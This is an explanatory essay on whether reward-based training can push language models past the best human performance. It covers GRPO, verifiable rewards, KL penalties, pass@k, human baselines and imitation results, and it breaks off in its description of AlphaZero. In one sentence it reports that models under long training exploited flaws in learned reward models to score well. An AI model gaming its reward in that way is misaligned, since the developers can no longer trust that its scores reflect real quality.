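# Whether reinforcement learning can make language models superhuman at narrow tasks

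## How a language model is trained with rewards

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. ChatGPT and its competitors run on such models. Reinforcement learning is an older family of methods in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes to get more reward in future. Developers have applied reinforcement learning to language models since about 2019, and have rapidly increased the computing power they use for it since OpenAI released its model o1 in late 2024 (see Lambert's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

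Some argue that reinforcement learning could take language models past human performance because it trains them to maximise a score rather than to copy people. If the score ranks answers correctly, including answers better than any person has given, the training objective has no ceiling at the human level. Judging this argument requires knowing how the training works, starting with what a model can do before it receives any reward.

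### Imitation comes first

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first stage, called pretraining, they train the model on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, adjusting its parameters (the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. This gives the model a great deal of knowledge but does not train it to answer questions. In Lambert's example, a freshly pretrained model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may extend the pattern with "What is the capital of Germany?"

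Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. The training works the same way as pretraining but uses a smaller and better set of text. In both stages, the model improves by assigning higher probability to text it did not write.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argued that a model trained to replicate human reasoning can do no better than the examples people give it, and that these examples also keep it from finding better, less human-like ways of reasoning. In an experiment that produced a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company therefore started reward training directly from a pretrained model, skipping supervised fine-tuning. Most projects include that stage, so from here on "base model" means the model just before the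 reward training under discussion, whatever earlier training it has had.

### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy if we treat the prompt as the situation and the complete answer as the action. For a model with parameters $\theta$, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An attempt (papers also say "rollout" or "sample") is one complete answer that is sampled from the policy and scored.

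Lambert points out that this differs greatly from textbook reinforcement learning. A thermostat learning to heat a room acts repeatedly, and each action changes the temperature it responds to next. A language model usually receives one prompt, gives one answer and gets one score, which ends the episode. It also starts with what it learned in pretraining, while the thermostat starts by acting at random.

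Training aims to maximise the expected reward, the average score over prompts from the training set and over the answers that the model gives to them:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the expected reward is the model's success rate.

To raise $J$, the trainer needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest. At first sight this looks impossible to compute, because the score may come from a program that runs tests, and nobody can differentiate that. But for a single prompt $J$ is the sum over all answers of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, and only the first factor depends on $\theta$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient becomes

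$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

This formula is the policy gradient. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ more probable, and the score sets how far to move in that direction. Because the formula is an average over the model's own answers, the trainer can estimate it by sampling some answers and scoring them, and nobody has to write a correct answer for the model to copy. However, an answer that is never sampled contributes nothing to the estimate.

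### One training step

A gradient estimated from a handful of attempts, each scored 0 or 1, is very noisy. The standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline from each score, which is a number that does not depend on the answer. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, so pushing every answer equally has no net effect. An attempt's advantage is its score relative to the expected score.

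An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the baseline with a second neural network about as large as the model itself. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, did away with that network. Their method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, samples several attempts at the same prompt and uses the group's average score as the baseline. The advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ is

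$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their mean.

If a model makes four attempts at a mathematics problem and only the first is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4}$, or about 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The trainer then changes the parameters to make the first answer more probable and the other three less probable, weighting the correct answer three times as heavily as each wrong one. A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer; if three of the four attempts had succeeded, each success would have received only +0.58.

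Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the total update for a prompt when scores are 0 or 1. If $k$ of $G$ attempts are correct, the average direction of the wrong attempts is subtracted from that of the correct ones, and the difference is multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This multiplier is 0.433 in the example and peaks at 0.5 when the group splits evenly. It is zero when all attempts get the same score, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

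Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Some drop the division because it skews training towards very easy and very hard problems. Lambert sees a drawback in dropping it, because problems that the model solves only once or twice in a group then have less effect on training. Under the formula, other things equal, a problem solved in one of sixteen attempts produces about half as large an update as one solved in eight if the division is kept, and about a quarter as large if it is dropped.

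In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so a correct answer that contains a muddled step becomes more probable as a whole, including that step. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately. Implementations use clipping to limit how much one batch of attempts can change the policy, so progress comes from many small updates. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

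Shao and colleagues use one formula to describe both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, which is training by imitation. In this formula, training adds up the directions that make certain texts more probable, each multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the texts come from outside the model and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the texts are the model's own attempts and the coefficient is the advantage, which can be negative. The source of the texts makes a difference by itself. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned a small model of 1.3 billion parameters on correct answers only. One run used answers from the model as it was at the start, and the other used answers from the model as it currently stood. The two runs were about level early on, but the second later pulled clearly ahead. The team's explanation is that the model's attempts change as the model does, so fresh attempts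 carry information that the old ones lack. A fixed set of human examples cannot change as the model improves.

### Where the score comes from

This training works with any source of scores. Human preference was the first to become common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such judgements. The reward model then scores the language model's attempts. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early example, on comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert. The method suits requests that have no single right answer but where some answers are clearer or more complete than others, such as explaining opportunity cost to a beginner.

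In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a verifier, a program or procedure that checks the model's answer. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the name in *Tülu 3* for training in which the model receives a reward only if the verifier finds its answer correct. In Lambert's illustration, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It puts its result in a marked box, and a few lines of code compare the contents with 77. If the model is asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, it receives the reward if the function passes a set of tests, such as returning 55 for the tenth number.

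Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards, but changed the name because a verifier need not contain the correct answer. For example, a test suite can accept a program that nobody has written before. This matters for a model meant to surpass people, because an answer key covers only questions that somebody has already solved.

RLHF and RLVR differ in where the reward comes from, but everything else can be the same, including the use of GRPO. Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO with a learned reward model, though they trained it on judgments of right and wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward came only from rules, with equal weight given to a correct answer and the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because, in long training runs, models had found ways to score well by exploiting such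 a reward model's flaws. Many finished products go through both kinds of training. In the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor meant for general use, the company used preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked the same exploitation.

### The KL penalty

The objective often contains a second term, which pulls the policy back towards a fixed reference model, usually the base model:

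$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the policy and reference distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. RLHF needs this penalty because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that moves far from ordinary text is likely to produce answers that the reward model scores incorrectly.

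This penalty is a partial exception to the claim that nothing in the objective refers to the human level, because the reference model learned from human text and a high $\beta$ would keep the policy close to it. In RLVR the penalty is usually weak. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.04, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 0.001. At 0.001, making an answer 100 times as probable as it was under the reference model reduces the reward by about 0.005 (the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6), while a correct answer adds 1 point. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps, so the reference changed along with the model. *AgentMath* (2025), a project that trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and Lambert reports that many reasoning projects now do the same.

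### Measuring success over several attempts: pass@k

Because a language model answers at random according to its probabilities, it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

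$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has a pass@1 of 25%, a pass@4 of 68% and a pass@10 of 94%. Even a success rate of 1% gives a pass@100 of 63%.

In practice nobody knows $p$ exactly. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives values that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced the estimator now in general use, demonstrates. Its authors instead sample $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ among them would include a success:

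$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For the group with one success in four attempts, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%, while the simpler formula gives 44%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimator assumes independent attempts at the same prompt.

Researchers compute pass@k for each problem and then average over the whole set. Averaging the success rates first would hide the difference between a model that solves every problem a quarter of the time and one that always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 25%, but at ten attempts the first reaches 94% and the second is still at 25%. A high pass@k also doesn't mean that a user gets the right answer, since a person or program still has to pick it out from among the $k$ attempts.

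## What counts as narrow superhuman performance

Whether a model counts as superhuman can depend on how many attempts it gets at each problem. Suppose a mathematician solves half of a set of hard problems, and a model solves each of them on 1% of its attempts. The mathematician is far ahead if the model gets one attempt per problem (pass@1), but somewhat behind if the model gets 100 attempts and only one has to be correct (pass@100). Researchers have to make several choices like this one before they can test whether reward training made a model superhuman.

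### Published definitions

Researchers at Google DeepMind give a strict definition in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which sorts AI systems by how well they perform and how broad their abilities are. "Narrow" means a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and "superhuman", the highest level of performance, means "outperforming 100% of humans". One example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence and which they judge to be better than the world's top scientists. The levels below use percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's writing is not compared with that of people who cannot read. A system at the 99th percentile is only "exceptional". They put the chess computer Deep Blue at this level even though it beat the reigning world champion in 1997, but they call their placements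 approximate.

AI safety researchers have also used "narrowly superhuman" more loosely, for a model that has the potential to do better at some task than a large and relevant group of people, such as hired crowd workers. For example, a model trained on a lot of medical text may be able to give better health advice than strangers on the internet, even if by default it writes like one of them. This definition is sensible for studying how people can supervise a model with more knowledge than they have. It is too weak for the argument about rewards, because a model could outperform the strangers just by imitating doctors.

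*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term and lists what it could mean: better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than all of humanity together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses large groups of human experts as its benchmark for general superintelligence, partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives.

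The argument predicts that training can find ways of doing a task that no person has found, so the bar that suits it is the best person. From here on, a system $A$ has narrow superhuman performance at a task if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[q(x, A)\big] \;>\; \max_{h \in H}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[q(x, h)\big]$$

where $D$ is a stated family of problems, $q$ is the true quality of the answer to problem $x$, and $H$ is the human reference, meaning the people on the other side of the comparison and the conditions they worked under. Ideally $H$ contains the best people alive. If it contains only average experts, a win shows that the system is better than average experts, which is worth knowing but is a smaller claim.

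### The people and their working conditions

Many human baselines are weak. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how researchers obtained the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which the best programs beat people in six. For one task, yes-or-no questions about a passage, the human score of 89% came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test set. The best of the five leading programs scored 92.4%, but a sample that small has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so chance could explain the whole lead. On another task, workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that the programs were superhuman, or that they weren't. The problem extends beyond SuperGLUE. Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous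 and Transparent Human Baselines*, reviewed 113 human baselines in AI evaluations and found shortcomings in their methods.

Even with good data, what "human level" means depends on which people the model is compared with. On *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark that spreads the relevant information over several cards, GPT-4.1 performed at the level of the average participant and GPT-5 at the 95th percentile, which the paper labels expert level. Either model could be described as having reached human level.

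*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a much stronger human reference. The benchmark measures how well a researcher designs experiments and learns from the results, using eight problems in AI development. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, at least two for each problem, and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The bar for each problem was the best human attempt, which is still some way below what the best person alive could do. The best of $n$ people drawn at random from a population ranks, on average, above a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of that population, so the best of three is at about the 75th percentile, and reaching the 99th would take 99 people.

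The people and the models in *TasteVal* worked under the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor and 120 hours of elapsed time. Both described their experiments to the same AI programmer, which wrote and ran the code, so differences in coding skill did not affect the comparison. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Researchers making such comparisons must choose whether to allow people this help. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which they say is more informative to compare with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is what the car would replace.

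Even with equal time and computing, the best model on *TasteVal*, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn think spending as much on the model as on the experts could improve its results substantially, so their conditions may understate what it can do.

Performance also depends on the information provided, and the effect of that information varies with the time allowed. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a redshift estimation task where a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Without extra information, AI agents did worse with a long time budget than with a short one (−0.713 against −0.429), apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. With information about the interface, they did better with the long budget (−0.380 against −0.605). A comparison between people and a model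 could therefore favor either side if only one of them gets instructions.

### The score and the range of problems

Suppose a model gives an answer better than any person's once in twenty attempts, and poor answers otherwise. Its best score is above the human level, but its average is probably far below. Which score matters depends on the use. The best score is enough for a mathematician who needs one good proof. A hospital needs every dose to be right, and a model that is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten independent cases all right. The average over single attempts is the most direct test of whether reinforcement learning can make models superhuman, because reward training maximises that average.

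The lead must also be larger than chance would produce. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes dividing the model's average lead over a group of human experts across a family of tasks by the standard error of that lead, and requiring a result of at least about 2. If a model leads by 3 points on average, and the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, then 25 tasks give a standard error of $10/\sqrt{25} = 2$ and a result of 1.5, which fails. With 100 tasks, the same lead gives 3 and passes. Even a trivial lead will pass with enough tasks, so evaluators must also report the size of the lead. On seven of the *TasteVal* problems, the model Fable 5.1 appeared to be 1.68 times as efficient as the experts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been less efficient.

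"Narrow" can also mean many things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise Morris and colleagues for treating systems as either narrow or general, and propose five levels of generality instead. The practical way to test a narrow claim is to name the family of problems it covers and use new problems from that family. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, which the party making the claim usually chooses. Declerck and colleagues cite a question-answering model whose accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

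A system sets a record when it finds a better solution to an open problem than anyone had before. A record is good evidence that reward training or search can go beyond known human solutions, but it does not show that the system would beat people on other problems of the same kind.

### The model and the system around it

Products and research projects often combine a trained model with other components, such as code that samples hundreds of attempts, a checker that rejects bad ones, tools, or a second model that revises drafts. Sampling, checking and revising after training to submit the best answer is called test-time search. The model and these components together form a system, which can be superhuman even when the model alone is not.

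The distinction between a model's own work and search is partly a matter of convention, since a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer also tries ideas and discards them. A workable rule is to count everything the model writes within one attempt as its own work, and anything outside code does across attempts as search. In both cases, evaluations still need to report how much computation was used. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that, with the same model and surrounding software, runs that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs), though a run that is going well may simply continue for longer.

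### Hard cases

A model that gives the same answers as an expert in a thousandth of the time may qualify if the task has a deadline, because the speed may lead to better answers. Without a deadline, the model is only faster, which doesn't support the idea that rewards uncover better methods. Some measures of efficiency do reflect skill, however. *TasteVal* reports that Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half as much experimental computing to reach the same score. This figure excludes the time the model spent thinking, so the advantage came from choosing experiments well. That is a difference in skill, but it doesn't mean the model ended with a better result. Jaffe and Sherburn measure final results separately and find much slower progress. The models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every 3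 months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period since 2023.

A model can also outperform every individual expert by learning to give their majority answer. Suppose five experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority answer is then right 94% of the time, so a model that gives it beats each expert without knowing anything the group doesn't. Real experts make many of the same mistakes, so the actual gain is smaller. Such a model is superhuman compared with individuals but only equal to the group. Imitation alone can produce this result, so it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning made the model superhuman. Human baselines also differ in whether they measure the group or individuals. Most SuperGLUE tasks used a majority vote for the human score, but one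 averaged the scores of individuals, which is easier to beat.

A system that makes a thousand attempts at a task can beat the best human even if the model's typical attempt is well below that person's level. If the scores of the attempts follow a bell curve, the best of a thousand will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Whether this counts as superhuman performance depends on how the best attempt is chosen. If the system can recognise it, for example with a proof checker, and submits only that one, the comparison is fair, because people discard drafts too. If the system submits all thousand and the official scoring picks out the best, the person should also get a thousand submissions. In either case, the result should be credited to the system as a whole, since the model alone may still be far below the human level.

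The last difficult case is a human score measured on faulty labels. Declerck and colleagues found a reading question in SuperGLUE about what changes an object's motion, where the answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so a careful reader must lose a mark. If a test's key is wrong on 10% of questions, someone who answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that has learned the habits of the people who wrote the key might score 95% by reproducing half of their errors, and so appear superhuman even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

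This seems to happen in practice. *HUME* (2025) compared people with 13 models on tasks such as judging how similar two texts are. On 14 of 26 tasks, the models' scores fell outside the range expected for people, often where the human annotators disagreed with each other. *HUME* suggests that apparent superhuman scores on these tasks may come from fitting quirks of the data. Faulty labels can also hide a superhuman model, because it loses marks for giving a correct answer when the label is wrong. In the definition above, $q$ is therefore the true quality of an answer, and a benchmark score is only an estimate of it.

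### What caused the result

Morris and colleagues deliberately define their levels by what a system can do, not how it does it. That suits a measure of progress, but the argument about rewards depends on how the system was trained. AlphaFold surpassed human predictions through supervised training because it learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had determined by experiment, rather than from people's guesses. So a narrow superhuman result supports the argument only if reward training, rather than imitation data or search, took the system past the human reference.

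The cleanest way to find out is to test the same model before and after reward training, with and without the same search. Here is an invented example in which the best person scores 70%:

| | One attempt | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 65% |
| After reward training | 60% | 80% |

Neither search nor reward training passes 70% by itself, but together they do, so adding reward training to search took the system from below the best person to above. If the base model with search had scored 75%, the system would have been superhuman before any reward training, which would only have improved it further. Fine-tuning the base model on the best available answers would also help, by showing how far imitation gets with similar effort. The source of those answers needs checking, because if a model trained with rewards wrote them, the imitation result would include some of the effect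 of rewards. *TasteVal* compares finished models, so its results do not show how much of Opus 5.5's lead came from rewards.

### A checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions, the statistical uncertainty and any important differences from the test that the AI took. Judging whether a result supports the argument about rewards takes a few more questions:

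1. Who are the people in the human reference, and how close are they to the best at this task?
2. Did they have the same time, tools, information and number of submissions as the system, and what did each side cost?
3. Is the score an average, a best result or a measure of reliability, and is the lead too large to be chance?
4. Did the test use new problems from a stated family, or is the result a record on one problem?
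5. Does the claim concern the model on a single attempt or a system with search, and what selected the final answer?
6. Has anyone checked the scoring where the system and the people disagree?
7. How do the base model and a model trained by imitation perform under the same conditions, with the same search?

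## The argument and its premises

The claim that rewards can make language models better than people at a task predates the large-scale use of rewards to train them. *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance*, a note posted online in January 2023, argued that once a model nears human level at a task and developers have a reward for better performance, the model rapidly surpasses people. The note predicted superhuman reasoning, search and reading comprehension within the year. Its argument goes from having a reward to superhuman performance in a single step, but that step depends on at least five premises.

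### The five premises

1. The reward scores answers by their true quality, including answers better than any person's.
2. Some setting of the model's parameters gives answers whose average quality is above that of the best person.
3. During training, the model samples enough high-scoring attempts to learn from.
4. If such a setting exists and the model samples such attempts, the updates raise its average reward on the training problems above what the best person would get, before the budget runs out.
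5. The gain holds on new problems of the same kind.

The conclusion follows from these premises. Premises 2 and 3 meet the two conditions in premise 4, so the trained model earns a higher average reward on the training problems than the best person would. The higher reward means higher quality (premise 1), and the lead carries over to new problems (premise 5), so the model achieves narrow superhuman performance as defined above.

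Premise 1 requires slightly more than a correct ranking, because the definition compares averages. Suppose a problem has three possible answers, of quality 0, 6 and 10, and the reward gives them 0, 0.9 and 1. The ranking is correct, but a model that always gives the middle answer has an average reward of 0.9 and an average quality of 6, while a model that gives the best answer 70% of the time and the worst answer otherwise has an average reward of only 0.7 and an average quality of 7. Training on this reward would lead to the worse model. The problem doesn't arise if the reward is proportional to quality, or if every answer is simply right or wrong.

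Each premise can fail in its own way:

- Premise 1 fails if doctors grade a model's medical advice by whether they agree with it. Advice that is better than theirs but looks odd to them gets a low score, and training makes it rarer.
- Factoring large numbers is a likely failure of premise 2. The reward is perfect, since a program can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. But nobody knows a way to factor numbers of many hundreds of digits in a feasible time on an ordinary computer, and perhaps no language model that anyone could afford to run can do it.
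- Premise 3 fails if the task is to guess a nine-digit code. Nearly every group of attempts scores all zeros, so the model has nothing to learn from.
- Premise 4 fails if successes do turn up but the developer runs out of money first, or if updates that help with one kind of problem undo the progress on another.
- Premise 5 fails if the model memorises the answers to its 10,000 training problems. It then gets full reward and may be no better at the next problem.

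If a premise is false, the argument gives no reason to expect superhuman performance, but its conclusion could still be true. A language model might surpass human experts by another route, as AlphaFold did. The common observation that nothing in the objective stops at the human level is much weaker than the argument, because it implies only that training would reward superhuman performance, not that training would produce it.

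### What imitation and reward training aim at

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work out what imitation aims at in an idealised case. There are $k$ experts, and a randomly chosen expert answers each question. A model with unlimited data and no limits on what it can represent then learns the average of the experts' probabilities:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

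A model that samples from this average gets the average of the experts' scores. If three experts answer 50%, 60% and 70% of questions correctly, the model gets 60%. It can match the best expert only if all the experts are equally good.

Reward training without a KL penalty aims to put all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, whoever might or might not have written them. With a penalty of weight $b$ (the $\beta$ of the earlier formula), it aims at a compromise between the reward and the base model $\pi_0$:

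$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/b}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/b}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the target, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which for a single prompt becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = b \log Z - b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ has the highest possible value.

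When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a base success rate of $p$ becomes

$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/b}}{p\, e^{1/b} + 1 - p}$$

With $b = 0.1$, the odds of success grow by a factor of $e^{1/b}$, or about 22,026. A base model that succeeds 1% of the time has odds of 1 to 99, which become about 222 to 1, a success rate of 99.6%. A success rate of one in 10,000 becomes 69%, and one in a million becomes 2.2%. One in a billion becomes only 0.002%, so the target is still a model that almost always fails.

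In theory, a weaker penalty removes this limit. At $b = 0.001$, the value used in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the factor has 435 digits, so the target is almost certain success however rare success was before. Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek also did, has a similar effect. If the policy reached its target in each round, three rounds at $b = 0.1$ would raise a success rate of one in a billion to 0.002%, then 33%, then 99.99%. But the policy can only move towards the target by sampling successes. At a success rate of one in a billion, the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would have had only about a 0.5% chance of including even one success.

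The penalty can also hold a model near the human level when the reward is correct and the better answers are not especially rare. Suppose a base model matches the best person's answer on 10% of attempts, for a reward of 0.7, and gives a better answer on 0.1%, for a reward of 0.9. Its other answers get 0. With $b = 0.1$, the target policy gives the better answer about 7% of the time and the human-level one 92% of the time. The extra 0.2 of reward multiplies the odds of the better answer over the human-level one by $e^2$, or about 7.4, but the base model gives the human-level answer 100 times as often. With $b = 0.01$, the target policy gives the better answer almost every time.

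### When imitation passes its teachers

Imitation is less limited than this contrast suggests. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform every expert it learned from if it gives its most probable answer instead of sampling at random. Developers control how randomly a model samples with a setting called temperature. Lowering it toward zero concentrates the probability on the most likely answers.

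The proof covers a case where each expert knows one field and guesses in the others. With three experts, three equally common fields and four possible answers per question, each expert scores 50%, getting every question right in its own field and a quarter of them right in the other two. The averaged distribution gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 and each wrong answer 1/6. Sampling from it also scores 50%, but always picking the likeliest answer scores 100%, because the guesses are spread evenly over all four answers while the expert who knows the field always gives the right one. The majority vote of five experts discussed earlier works the same way.

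The team tested this on chess. They trained models of 50 million parameters to continue written records of games from the website Lichess, and limited each model to games by players up to a certain rating. The models received no board or list of rules. Each then played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players vary less in their moves, leaving fewer individual mistakes to cancel. They measured less variety in that model's training data, though only in positions common enough to compare.

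A rating of 1500 is ordinary for an amateur, so these models outplayed weak players but came nowhere near the best. Zhang and colleagues stress that cancelling errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. The method works only when the right answer is the most common one. If a base model gives the correct answer 1% of the time and the same popular mistake 60% of the time, lowering the temperature makes it wrong every time, while the reward target at $b = 0.1$ makes it right 99.6% of the time. Unlike a lower temperature, a reward can promote an answer that is rare among people, provided the model sometimes gives it.

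Imitation may let a model outperform its sources in ways other than cancelling their errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "skill denoising", "skill selection" and "skill generalization", and uses simulated experts to study how diverse data helps a model outperform its sources.

Imitation also might not stop at the human level for a more basic reason. Zhang and colleagues assume that the experts see the same question as the model, but the writer of a text often knows things that the model has to work out. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of an internet list in which each entry is the product of two primes followed by the primes. A person can write the entry "8633, 89, 97" by choosing the primes and multiplying them, but a model predicting it from left to right has to factor 8,633. Similarly, the results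 section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and predicting it from the preceding text may take more understanding than anyone had before the experiment.

Commenters on the post mostly accepted that predicting text keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, but some thought Yudkowsky's reasoning was flawed. One objection was that the best possible score on a prediction task is little evidence of the score a particular system will reach. The argument about rewards has the same weakness on its own, and premises 2 to 4 are meant to address it.

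Yudkowsky also compares a predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to foresee their mistakes and act them out. A model continuing an average student's homework should likewise include typical errors, even if it could solve the problems. If pretrained models have such hidden ability, rewarding correct answers could bring it out quickly. Much of the improvement after reward training would then come from what the model had learned by imitation.

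### The precedents in games

The best evidence that rewards alone can make a program better than people comes from board games. An early example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. It learned by playing against itself, and after each move it adjusted its previous estimate of who would win towards its new one. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit this technique, called temporal difference learning, with superhuman performance in backgammon.

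In 2017 DeepMind applied self-play to Go with AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then simplified the method and extended it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero, which they described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

AlphaZero starts with a neural network whose parameters are random. For any position, the network computes a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the result, $v$, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each training move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might go on, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It spends more simulations on moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, or have had few visits. The share of simulations that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$,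 and the program picks its move from these. When the game ends with result $z$, training reduces the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

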